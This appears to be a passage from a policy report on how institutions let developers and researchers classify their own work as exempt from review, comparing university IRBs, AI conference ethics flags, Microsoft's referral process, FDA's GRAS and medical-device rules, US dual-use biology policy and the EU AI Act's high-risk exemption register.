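Wisconsin gave up some of its screening. Staff turned the questions they had been asking project leaders aloud into a decision tree, had the university's lawyers review it, and released it in 2013. People with straightforward quality-improvement projects could then certify for themselves that their work was not research, and anyone with a complicated project could still ask the IRB office. Formal submissions fell by 30 per cent in the first year and another 30 per cent in the second, to about half the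 original number. The office used the time it saved for exempt and expedited studies.

A few people misread the questions and certified research as quality improvement. Another university office stopped them and sent them back to the IRB, which then looked for the question that had misled them. But the IRB learned of these cases only because the projects happened to pass through that office. A misclassified project that needed nothing from it could have gone ahead unnoticed.

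### Stanford ties review to money

Much AI research falls outside an IRB's remit, so an IRB can't screen it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under federal rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project that trains a model to predict which students will drop out may involve no human subjects in the legal sense, yet using the model could later divert help from the students who need it most. Researchers can get voluntary ethics advice on such projects, but only those who already care about these effects seek it out.

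Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to get around this. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) must submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. HAI first judges the proposals on merit, then sends those it wants to fund to a faculty panel whose members come from fields ranging from anthropology to medicine. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*, two panel members read each proposal. The panel may point out new risks, ask how a promised safeguard will work or suggest collaborators. HAI releases the money only when the process is complete.

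Under this system, applying for funding triggers the review, so nobody has to flag the project. The panel judges whether the researchers' statement is good enough. If it thinks the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, it can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all of the large grants and on 29 per cent of the small ones. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million. The panel's review was still a condition of the small grants in Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025).

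After the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said that the review had influenced the design of their project. These answers were self-reported, and researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to answer favourably, although Stanford used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme. In one more concrete case, a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised while writing its statement that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The team proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its use. After the panel judged this too weak, the researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help.

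Reviewing every proposal is manageable at a few dozen a year. According to the panel's records, 80 per cent of HAI projects carried a risk of bias and 61 per cent a risk of deliberate misuse. A trigger based on those risks would have exempted few projects, so reviewing all of them added few reviews. But the panel never reviews Stanford projects funded from other sources, however risky they are.

Stanford's researchers write the first account of their own projects' risks. Horizon 2020, the EU's much larger research programme for 2014 to 2020, gives some idea of how much such accounts leave out. Every grant applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and ethics experts then reviewed the proposals in line for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compares the issues each group identified in 4,936 proposals that the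 experts had cleared only on conditions.

| Field | Issues applicants identified | Issues experts identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |

The gap is widest in the group that includes information science. The figures exaggerate it somewhat because they exclude the 42 per cent of proposals that raised no issue or that the experts cleared outright, and applicants had presumably done better on those. The largest differences also concerned work in non-EU countries and environment, health and safety, which some applicants may have thought of as paperwork. Even so, a second reader who saw only the written proposal found many issues that the applicants had not declared.

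### Flags at AI conferences

AI conferences look at ethics when the research is largely finished. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors first classify their own work by stating whether it conforms "in every respect" with the conference's code of ethics. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of scientific results, includes its completed form. The answer to this question is yes, and the only justification given is that the authors have reviewed and followed the code.

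Ordinary reviewers and the chairs above them can then flag a concern about a paper. Ethics reviewers mainly see papers flagged in this way, according to the call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). They describe the risks and suggest remedies, but only the programme committee accepts or rejects papers. It rarely rejects a paper on ethical grounds, and does so for gross violations of the code.

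In 2023, NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers, and its programme committee flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8 per cent (NeurIPS, 2023). At a similar conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026 (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026).

Many flags are needless referrals. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) report that a "huge majority" of the papers flagged at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, arrived without a justification. Others were flagged only because they lacked an optional section on ethics. Ethics chairs there now make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the programme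 chairs likewise confirm a concern before they bring in extra reviewers. NeurIPS made it harder to flag a paper. In 2022, its reviewers named no area of concern for 80 of the 362 flagged papers in the main track, and from 2023 they had to name at least one.

Missed cases are harder to count. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) accepts that ordinary reviewers, who may lack the expertise or the time, will fail to flag some papers that need a closer look. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that, for most of them, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. If each of four reviewers independently had a one-in-four chance of noticing a problem, all four would miss it about 32 per cent of the time.

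Reviewers also depend on what authors choose to report. One reviewer interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) doubted that a reader could tell whether research was ethical, rather than only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". Conferences also don't always have specialist help where they need it. In 2021, NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and fairness for 34 papers with such issues, but only 13 with legal expertise for 28 papers.

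The flags seem to change little. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and compared them with later versions submitted elsewhere or posted. In 217 cases nothing relevant to the flag had changed, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they described the work. In only 76 cases (17 per cent) had they changed the methods or procedures in question, such as by removing identifying details, seeking consent or adding a safety test, and some may have done so for other reasons.

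This is strong evidence that a flag has little effect once the conference has rejected the paper, but weaker evidence about conference review as a whole. The sample leaves out accepted papers, whose authors had the most reason to comply, and projects abandoned after a flag. Some of the 370 papers without real changes may not have needed any, given how many careless flags ACL Rolling Review received. Timing probably explains part of the result, because authors have usually collected their data by the time a reviewer objects to how they did it. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before the full paper exists. They also want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that they cannot avoid an objection by changing conferences.

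### Referral inside a company

Microsoft has run an internal referral system since 2019. Staff must notify its Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", according to the company's statement to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks job applicants would plausibly meet the first criterion.

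The team building or selling the system flags the case, and the Office of Responsible AI reviews it and advises the team. The office handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the about 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases concerned AI agents and similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for particular customers.

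Applying the criteria takes judgement, so a team that doesn't recognise its product in them may never refer it. Microsoft has a second route that relies less on such judgement. For generative AI releases, employees answer a few factual questions, and rules written by specialists determine each release's risk level and requirements. Nearly 2,500 releases went through this process in the same twelve months. The process resembles the decision tool that US agencies proposed for exempt research but never built. Microsoft has also added quality control to check that the assessments suit the products, which would be important if teams learned which answers lead to less work.

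It is harder to say what the referrals changed. *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, from Biometric Update, reports Microsoft's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific applications. Some refusals are better evidence than none, since an office that never refused anything would be hard to take seriously. But the 450 cases could have led to improved products or only to approvals with minor comments.

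### Can a company's reviewers say no?

A university gains from research in general, but its screening office has almost no stake in whether a particular study goes ahead. A company's reviewers often do have a stake in the product they review. They work for the firm that will sell it, may own shares in that firm, and know that colleagues have promised a customer a date. Delaying a launch loses the company money at once, while the harm from wrongly allowing it may come years later and fall on people outside the company. A university office is therefore likely to refer too many projects for review, and a company office too few.

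At Microsoft, the council that oversees the responsible AI programme consists of corporate vice-presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales, under two of the company's most senior executives. They have the authority to make product teams comply, but they also answer for the products' success, and a reviewer who wants to stop a launch may eventually have to persuade them. Bernstein and colleagues warn that internal compliance structures can become "window dressing", and they think regulation can turn IRBs into window dressing too.

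Company size probably makes some difference. A large company with many products has a reputation to protect, and one scandal could cost it more than a single launch earns. Staff in its central office may then share the fear of bad publicity that makes universities cautious. The compliance manager at a 40-person firm with one product lacks this reason to be cautious.

Defenders of internal review can reply that insiders see projects early and know the facts. Experience at the conferences supports both points, since outside reviewers there arrive late and read only what the authors wrote. A company reviewer can ask for a change while it is still easy to make, talk to the engineers and try the product. Microsoft's central red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their faults, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and no conference reviewer could test a submitted paper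 in a similar way. Stanford's results also suggest that early review has more influence, but its 58 per cent comes from a survey and ICLR's 17 per cent from comparing papers, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much more.

A reviewer who knows the facts may still lack the power to act on them. Companies could borrow part of Stanford's answer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that industry might make review a condition of getting something every team needs, such as permission to hire, and an AI company could do the same with computing time. Teams could then no longer avoid review by not referring themselves. But HAI does not depend on sales of what it funds, whereas the executive who allocates engineers and computing time usually wants the product to ship. A developer deciding whether its newest model is dangerous faces the same conflict, with more at stake.

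A company can reduce the conflict by preventing product teams from deciding reviewers' pay and promotion, and by letting reviewers appeal to the board if an executive overrules them. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders report regularly to a committee of its board, and the company recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Outsiders could more easily judge whether such measures work if companies published how many referred projects their reviewers changed, delayed or refused, and how often someone senior overruled the reviewers.

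## How has self-classification worked in food, medical devices and dual-use biology?

A company's reviewers have more reason to be careful if an outsider can check what they decide. In three fields, US law or policy lets the regulated party classify its own product or project first and then adds some outside check. A food maker can decide alone that an ingredient is safe enough to skip government approval. A company that wants to test a medical device first judges how risky the study is, but an IRB has to agree. Biologists flag their own experiments if the results could also help someone do harm, and their university and the government then review the flagged experiments.

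### Food makers can decide in private

Since 1958, companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before putting a new additive in food. The law exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, for their intended use. Congress meant this for common ingredients such as oil and vinegar, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). To qualify, a substance must be widely known among qualified experts to be safe, and that knowledge must rest on scientific evidence or on common use in food before 1958.

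The company judges whether its substance meets this test, and may start selling it without telling FDA. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) notes that companies have had this freedom for nearly 70 years. Since 1997 they have also been able to notify FDA voluntarily. FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for the company's claim, or it may stop evaluating the notice if the company asks.

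The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). Companies sent FDA 274 notices between 1998 and 2008, about 25 a year. FDA had no questions about 211 of them, found the basis insufficient in 16 and stopped evaluating 41 at the company's request. Six were still pending. About 21 per cent of the notices FDA closed therefore ended without a "no questions" response, although some companies later submitted another notice for the same substance.

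That percentage is of little use for judging the ingredients FDA was never notified about. A company with strong evidence has a commercial reason to notify, because food manufacturers like to buy ingredients with a "no questions" letter. A company with weak evidence can discuss it informally with FDA, learn that it probably falls short, and never file. It may still sell the substance. According to GAO, so may a company that did file, even after FDA has found its notice insufficient, though FDA can take enforcement action if it concludes that the substance isn't GRAS.

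FDA officials told GAO that they could not estimate how many decisions companies made without notifying the agency. One international food company said it made about five a year, mostly for new uses of substances that were already GRAS for another purpose. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 estimate that about 1,000 additives were in use on the basis of such decisions, out of more than 10,000 that US rules allowed.

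The mistakes don't reliably come to light when they harm people, either. A packaged meal may contain dozens of ingredients, and health authorities can seldom trace an illness to one of them, especially one they don't know is there.

In 1997 FDA announced random audits of the records behind companies' decisions. GAO found that FDA never carried them out, and FDA could not have audited companies that had not notified it without first requiring notification. FDA officials replied that the law makes companies responsible for these decisions, and that GRAS substances generally pose little risk. The second reply, like the argument that exempt research is harmless, leaves out misclassified cases. Ten years after GAO's report, FDA had dealt with only a few of its criticisms, according to *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020).

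### Whom the companies ask

A company may leave the judgement to an employee, hire a consultant or convene a panel of experts. Neltner and colleagues identified which of the three made the judgement for each of the 451 notices that companies sent FDA between 1997 and 2012.

| Who decided that the substance was GRAS | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| Employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
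| Expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultants chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| Standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

Ten people filled 43 per cent of all the panel seats, and 225 of the 290 panels included at least one of them. One person sat on 128 panels. A panellist who wants more of this work has a reason not to disappoint the firms that offer it.

Neltner and colleagues did not examine whether any of the decisions were wrong, and they acknowledge that people with a financial conflict can still judge honestly. Experts who have sat on dozens of panels may also know the criteria better than newcomers. The study's figures come entirely from companies that chose to notify FDA, which could then review the evidence itself. Nobody has comparable figures for companies that did not notify FDA, and nobody reviews those companies' decisions a second time.

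Companies can share a review panel with less conflict of interest, as they do in the flavour industry. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 70 member companies at the time of the audit, ran a standing panel of eight academics who had to disclose their financial interests. The panel did not know which company had submitted a substance, and the company was not supposed to sell it until the panel had decided. The association reported the results to FDA, more than 2,600 since 1960. The panel still works for the industry, but no single company can choose who reviews its substances.

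Neltner and colleagues found that between 1997 and 2012, FDA only once sought out a GRAS decision that it had not been sent. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None had, and FDA found the notice that one of them later submitted insufficient. FDA sent warning letters to all four, and they apparently removed the caffeine. FDA had accepted caffeine as GRAS in cola, so anyone checking only the ingredient's name, and not its use, would have seen nothing wrong.

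### Must companies notify FDA now?

Companies can still sell substances they have judged to be "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without telling FDA. On 10 March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to end this route, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*. FDA published its plan on 11 August 2026. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) lists it as a proposed rule, open for comment until 9 December 2026. Officials were still asking for comments at a webinar in October, Sherman (2026) reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*.

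According to another law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the rule would take effect 60 days after FDA published a final version, and full notices would become compulsory 18 months after that. Even if FDA published the final rule on 1 January 2027, which would be remarkably quick, the notices would not be compulsory until about September 2028.

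The proposal would not require approval, and a company could keep selling a substance while FDA read its notice. For substances already on the market, the company could send a short filing that names the substance and its uses but need not explain why it is GRAS. FDA would put these filings on a public list. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports that FDA had filed more than 1,200 notices by March 2025, after some 27 years of the voluntary programme. If the estimate of 1,000 unnotified substances is about right, the short filings could add nearly that many in a single year.

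Making notification compulsory would change which cases FDA sees. Under the voluntary system, a company that expects problems can ask FDA to stop evaluating its notice without further consequence. Under the proposal, a company that did this would no longer meet its duty to notify. FDA would also have the list of decisions it lacked when it promised random audits in 1997.

The rule's weak point is its penalty. FDA does not claim that failing to notify would by itself make a food unlawful. It would treat the failure as one factor in choosing which substances to review after they reach the market, but it can't choose a substance it doesn't know about. The companies with the weakest evidence would therefore gain the most by not notifying. Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports complained to Henderson of a "lack of any real enforcement", which seems fair. He also complained that the rule would not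 apply to chemicals already in food, but there he overlooks the short filings.

FDA may also lack the power to require notices, let alone go further. *Self-GRAS No More?*, by the law firm AGG, expects a legal challenge and notes that FDA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to require them. According to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*, a federal court upheld the voluntary system in 2021, but only because the law can reasonably be read to permit it. The ruling left open whether the law would also permit a compulsory system.

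### Device makers need a board to agree

Federal rules on medical devices give the second decision to a body that has to read the study anyway. The rules divide most studies of unproven devices into those with significant risk and those without. Any device that could seriously endanger the health, safety or welfare of the people in the study counts as a significant-risk device, though implants and life-supporting devices are the obvious candidates.

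The sponsor, usually the company that makes the device, first decides whether the risk is significant. If it decides the risk is significant, it must apply to FDA, and the study can't start without approval from both FDA and an IRB. Otherwise, it briefly explains its reasoning to the IRB, which makes its own judgment. If the IRB agrees, it can approve the study, which may then begin without an application to FDA. If the IRB disagrees, the sponsor must report this to FDA within five working days and get FDA's approval before going ahead. FDA can overrule both the sponsor and the IRB, and either can ask FDA for a decision in advance if unsure.

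The board has to judge both the device and how the study will use it. FDA's guidance gives daily-wear contact lenses as an example of a device without significant risk, and extended-wear lenses as an example of a significant-risk device. If participants need an operation to have a device fitted, the board must count the risks of the operation too. Even when the board finds that the risk is not significant, it decides separately whether the risk is "minimal" in the sense that allows expedited review.

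This is a much stronger check than the one on food ingredients, because no sponsor can start based only on its own classification. Sponsors also can't easily shop around for a lenient board, because the first refusal to accept their classification is reported to FDA. But FDA normally hears only about disagreements. If 100 sponsors wrongly call their devices low-risk and IRBs catch 80 of them, FDA will learn of those 80 but probably not of the 20 that the IRBs missed.

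No one seems to have published a count of how often sponsors or boards get this decision wrong. The nearest evidence comes from an undercover test that GAO described to Congress in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a product for use after surgery, then sent the study plan to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it as unsafe. The third approved it without checking a false statement that FDA had already cleared the device for sale. One invented study isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the test concerned approval rather than the risk decision alone. But it suggests that a board's agreement is a weak safeguard unless the board checks what the sponsor tells it.

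### Biologists flag their own experiments

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose that someone could also use to cause harm, such as an experiment on how a virus spreads. In 2024, the federal government issued a policy for overseeing it. Investigators had to consider whether their project used an agent that the policy covered and whether it could produce one of a set of worrying results, such as resistance to treatment. If both were true, they referred the project to a review committee at their own institution. The committee confirmed or corrected the classification, and the federal agency paying for the work then made its own judgment.

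The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), a study of how biosafety staff judged the policy, describes it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded". The policy barely had time to operate, so there is no record of how well its self-flagging worked over several years.

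For the next year, the government stopped projects without a new system for classifying them. In June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued a notice on ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Gain-of-function research is, roughly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

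The new U.S. government policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of subjecting it to closer review. According to Clemson University's notice to researchers, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), seven outcomes define the banned work, including making an agent spread more easily, undermining vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen.

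The trigger has also changed. According to Cobb's (2026) summary for a federation of scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, earlier policies relied mainly on lists of regulated pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the potential consequences of the research. A list doesn't cover dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms. The new trigger closes that gap, but investigators must predict what their experiments might lead to before they run them.

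Researchers and universities must still identify risky work themselves and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for a grant. The biggest change is in who reviews the work after that. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, an independent board will replace the funding agency as reviewer, and every project that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work must go to it. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls these assessments "independent" and "top-down". They can be independent of a funder that wants its programme to succeed, but they still depend on researchers and universities noticing that a project needs review.

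Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the Chinese article's reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It looks as if some projects were referred needlessly, but nobody can tell how many without the study plans. Federal agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so it was due in the second half of November 2026.

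### What the government knows, and what a mistake costs

The three fields differ most in what happens after someone wrongly decides that no review is necessary.

| | Food ingredients | Medical devices | Dual-use biology, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government know about the decision? | Only if the company volunteers it | Usually not, if the IRB agrees | It has the grant application, but perhaps no flag on it |
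| Who can overturn it? | FDA, once it finds out | The IRB before the study starts, and FDA at any time | The university, the funder or the independent board |
| What can it cost whoever decided? | A warning letter and the loss of the product | A halt until FDA approves the study | Loss of funding and up to five years without new grants |
| Who may suffer harm? | Consumers, who are unlikely to know the cause | The participants, who consented to a study | Potentially anyone |

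Self-classification is easier to audit in federally funded biology than in food or medical devices, because applicants must describe their projects to get funding. The government therefore has a file on every funded project, including those that nobody flagged. An official could draw 200 unflagged applications at random and have specialists read them. FDA can't do this with food ingredients because it has no list to draw from, and for low-risk device studies it would have to collect the records from sponsors and IRBs.

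The penalties also create different incentives. A food company that doesn't notify FDA saves time and money and will probably never hear from the agency. A university that overlooks a dangerous experiment risks far more. Under the 2025 order, the government may treat a violation as the institution's own, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, and may bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. A cautious university will therefore refer any doubtful experiment for review. I expect many missed cases in food, many needless referrals in biology, and devices to fall somewhere between, but nobody has measured all three in the same way.

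### Where the likeness to AI fails

AI developers also classify their own products, and they have the same reasons to favour the classification that suits them. The compulsory registers and notices in some AI laws are closer to FDA's proposal than to its current voluntary system. But the arrangements in food, medical devices and dual-use biology each rely on something that AI mostly lacks.

The GRAS standard depends on a settled body of knowledge. Toxicologists have standard ways to test a substance at a given dose, and can say fairly clearly what their field knows about it. AI experts don't agree on what would make a powerful new model safe. A law that exempted AI models "generally recognized as safe" would either exempt almost none of the new ones or leave the decision to whichever experts the developer hired.

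A food ingredient stays the same after approval, and the company has to state which foods will contain it and how much. A device study has a fixed plan and a known number of participants. By contrast, millions of people may use a general-purpose AI model for purposes its developer never listed, and the developer may change the model several times a year.

The device arrangement adds little work because every such study already needs an IRB review to protect its participants, and the risk decision is only one more question in that review. Most AI products reach the public without review by a comparable board. To copy this arrangement, lawmakers would have to create the boards, find people to sit on them and stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

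In biology, the government's power over researchers comes largely from its grants. Threatening to withhold grants for five years would mean little to an AI company funded by investors and customers. The biology policy has the same weakness with privately funded research. The 2025 order called for a strategy on risky research without federal funding, but 虎嗅网 reports that the government now plans to address privately funded work through new legislation, which Congress would have to pass.

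One advantage of AI is that a model, unlike food that has been eaten, can be retested later. A developer can keep an exact copy from the day of the decision, along with its records of how customers used the model. An auditor could run new tests on that copy two years later to see whether the classification was right.

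## How does the EU check a provider that declares its own system not high-risk?

An auditor can retest an AI system only after learning that somebody decided it needed no review. The EU's AI Act sets up a register of these decisions, but the register covers only providers that claim an exemption for a system on the Act's high-risk list.

The duties for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so authorities have no enforcement record and readers can judge the arrangement only by its design.

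### From the list to the exemption

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area count. In employment they include filtering job applications and deciding whom to promote or dismiss. The list is exhaustive, so a harmful use that nobody thought of stays off it until the Commission amends it. (AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows a separate route.)

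Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it meets any of four conditions. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples of what it would accept and reject under each condition.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
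| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in how a teacher has graded | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new result |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the law relevant to benefit claims | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

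A provider that meets one condition does not have to prove separately that its system is safe. But the Commission also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and in light of a general test, which is that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system could be "preparatory" in the everyday sense and still lose the exemption because its output materially influences the decision of the official who reads it.

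The conditions also overlap. The Commission puts changing the format of data under condition (a) in one passage and converting the file formats of job applications under condition (d) in another. In its example of a searchable CV database, it calls the work a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), and then mistakenly cites condition (d). The database is exempt either way, but each provider has to name its condition in a public register, and if the people drafting the guidance mix up the conditions, providers will too.

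A provider can't rely on any of the four conditions if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data to evaluate anyone. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it doesn't have to involve any prediction or judgement.

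The bar can apply to systems that look harmless. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from their usual pattern of decisions. Such a tool might well meet condition (c), but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so its provider can't use the exemption. A similar tool that works only on anonymised records of past hiring can qualify for it.

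### What the provider has to write down

Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale or into use. The Commission expects the document to explain what the system is for, why it falls within a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give the document to an authority whenever it asks. A provider in doubt can ask the authority or the Commission's help desk for the Act.

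Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages customers to check before buying. But customers are imperfect checkers, because the exemption releases them as well as the provider from the high-risk duties. A customer has some reason to worry about losing a tool that an authority later reclassifies, but little reason to dispute a classification that saves it work.

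The more serious gap is that providers who conclude their system isn't on the list at all don't need the exemption, so they neither write the Article 6(4) assessment nor register. The Commission's recruitment examples show how little can separate a system that is high-risk, one that is listed but exempt, and one that isn't on the list.

| System | Commission's draft answer | Record the Act requires |
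|---|---|---|
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use | No exemption assessment or registration |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV, for the candidate alone | Not a listed use | No exemption assessment or registration |
| Writes job descriptions from requirements that a recruiter sets | Listed, but exempt | Written assessment and registration |
| Schedules interviews | Listed, but exempt | Written assessment and registration |
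| Writes job descriptions and decides what qualifications to require | High-risk | The full high-risk documentation and registration |

A provider that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off arguing that its product has nothing to do with recruitment than admitting that it does and claiming an exemption. The register will probably list the more careful companies.

### The objection period that lawmakers dropped

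In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a stronger check. A provider claiming its listed system posed no significant risk would have had to send a reasoned notification to a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The provider could have started selling before the three months ended, but it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

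The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not require this notification. Negotiators settled on the four conditions, the written assessment and the register. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, do not discuss why negotiators dropped the objection period. Workload is a plausible reason. If providers across the EU sent 5,000 notifications a year (an invented figure) and each took an official half a day, reading them would occupy about 11 people full time, not counting time spent testing systems or dealing with providers' lawyers. The EU as a whole could staff that, but the work would have fallen unevenly on national authorities, some of which barely existed.

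Later events give this worry some support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Under the 2023 plan, the three-month period might have ended in a country that had not yet set up an authority to read the notification, and the provider could have taken the lack of a reply as consent.

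Still, the notification would have given an official a deadline, whereas nobody has to read a register entry by any particular date. An objection in the third month would also have reached the provider while it had few customers, when changing a product is much easier than after two years of sales.

### The dispute over the register

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to end registration for exempt systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have kept the written assessment, which authorities could still request. The Commission reasoned that these systems pose no significant risk, so making providers register them was a disproportionate burden. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that the whole package of changes would save €297 million to €433 million, but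 did not show how much of that would come from ending registration.

As with exempt research, the danger is that some cases are wrongly exempted. The register exists to help people find those cases, because an authority can request a written assessment only from a provider it has thought to ask.

In January 2026, the EU's board of national privacy regulators and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions advised lawmakers to keep registration (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They warned that ending it would significantly undermine accountability and tempt providers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny.

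Lawmakers largely agreed, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the regulation they signed on 8 July 2026, but they deleted two of the nine items in the registration entry.

| Item | After the 2026 change | Use to someone checking |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider, anyone filing for it and any authorised representative | Kept | Shows whom to ask |
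| Trade name and other identifying reference | Kept | Links the entry to a product and its advertising |
| Description of the intended purpose | Kept | May reveal a high-risk use |
| The Article 6(3) condition claimed | Kept | Shows which argument the provider relies on |
| Status, such as on sale or recalled | Kept | Shows whether the question is still live |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption | Removed | Would have shown the provider's reasoning |
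| EU countries where the system is available | Removed | Would have shown which authorities should care |

The deletions save very little work, because a provider that has already written a full assessment could summarise it in ten minutes and presumably knows where it sells its product. The summary was the only part of the entry where the provider had to defend its claim publicly. Authorities can still request the assessment to see the reasoning, but Article 6(4) gives no such right to journalists, competitors or rejected job applicants. The public can't see the entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control, because those entries go into a closed part of the database.

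Losing the list of countries may matter more than it seems, because national authorities do most of the checking. An official in Lisbon who wants to review exempt hiring tools can no longer tell from the entries which ones are on sale in Portugal.

Even so, registration is compulsory, and Member States must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, including failure to register. This duty is stronger than the one FDA has proposed for food ingredients.

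### What an authority can do afterwards

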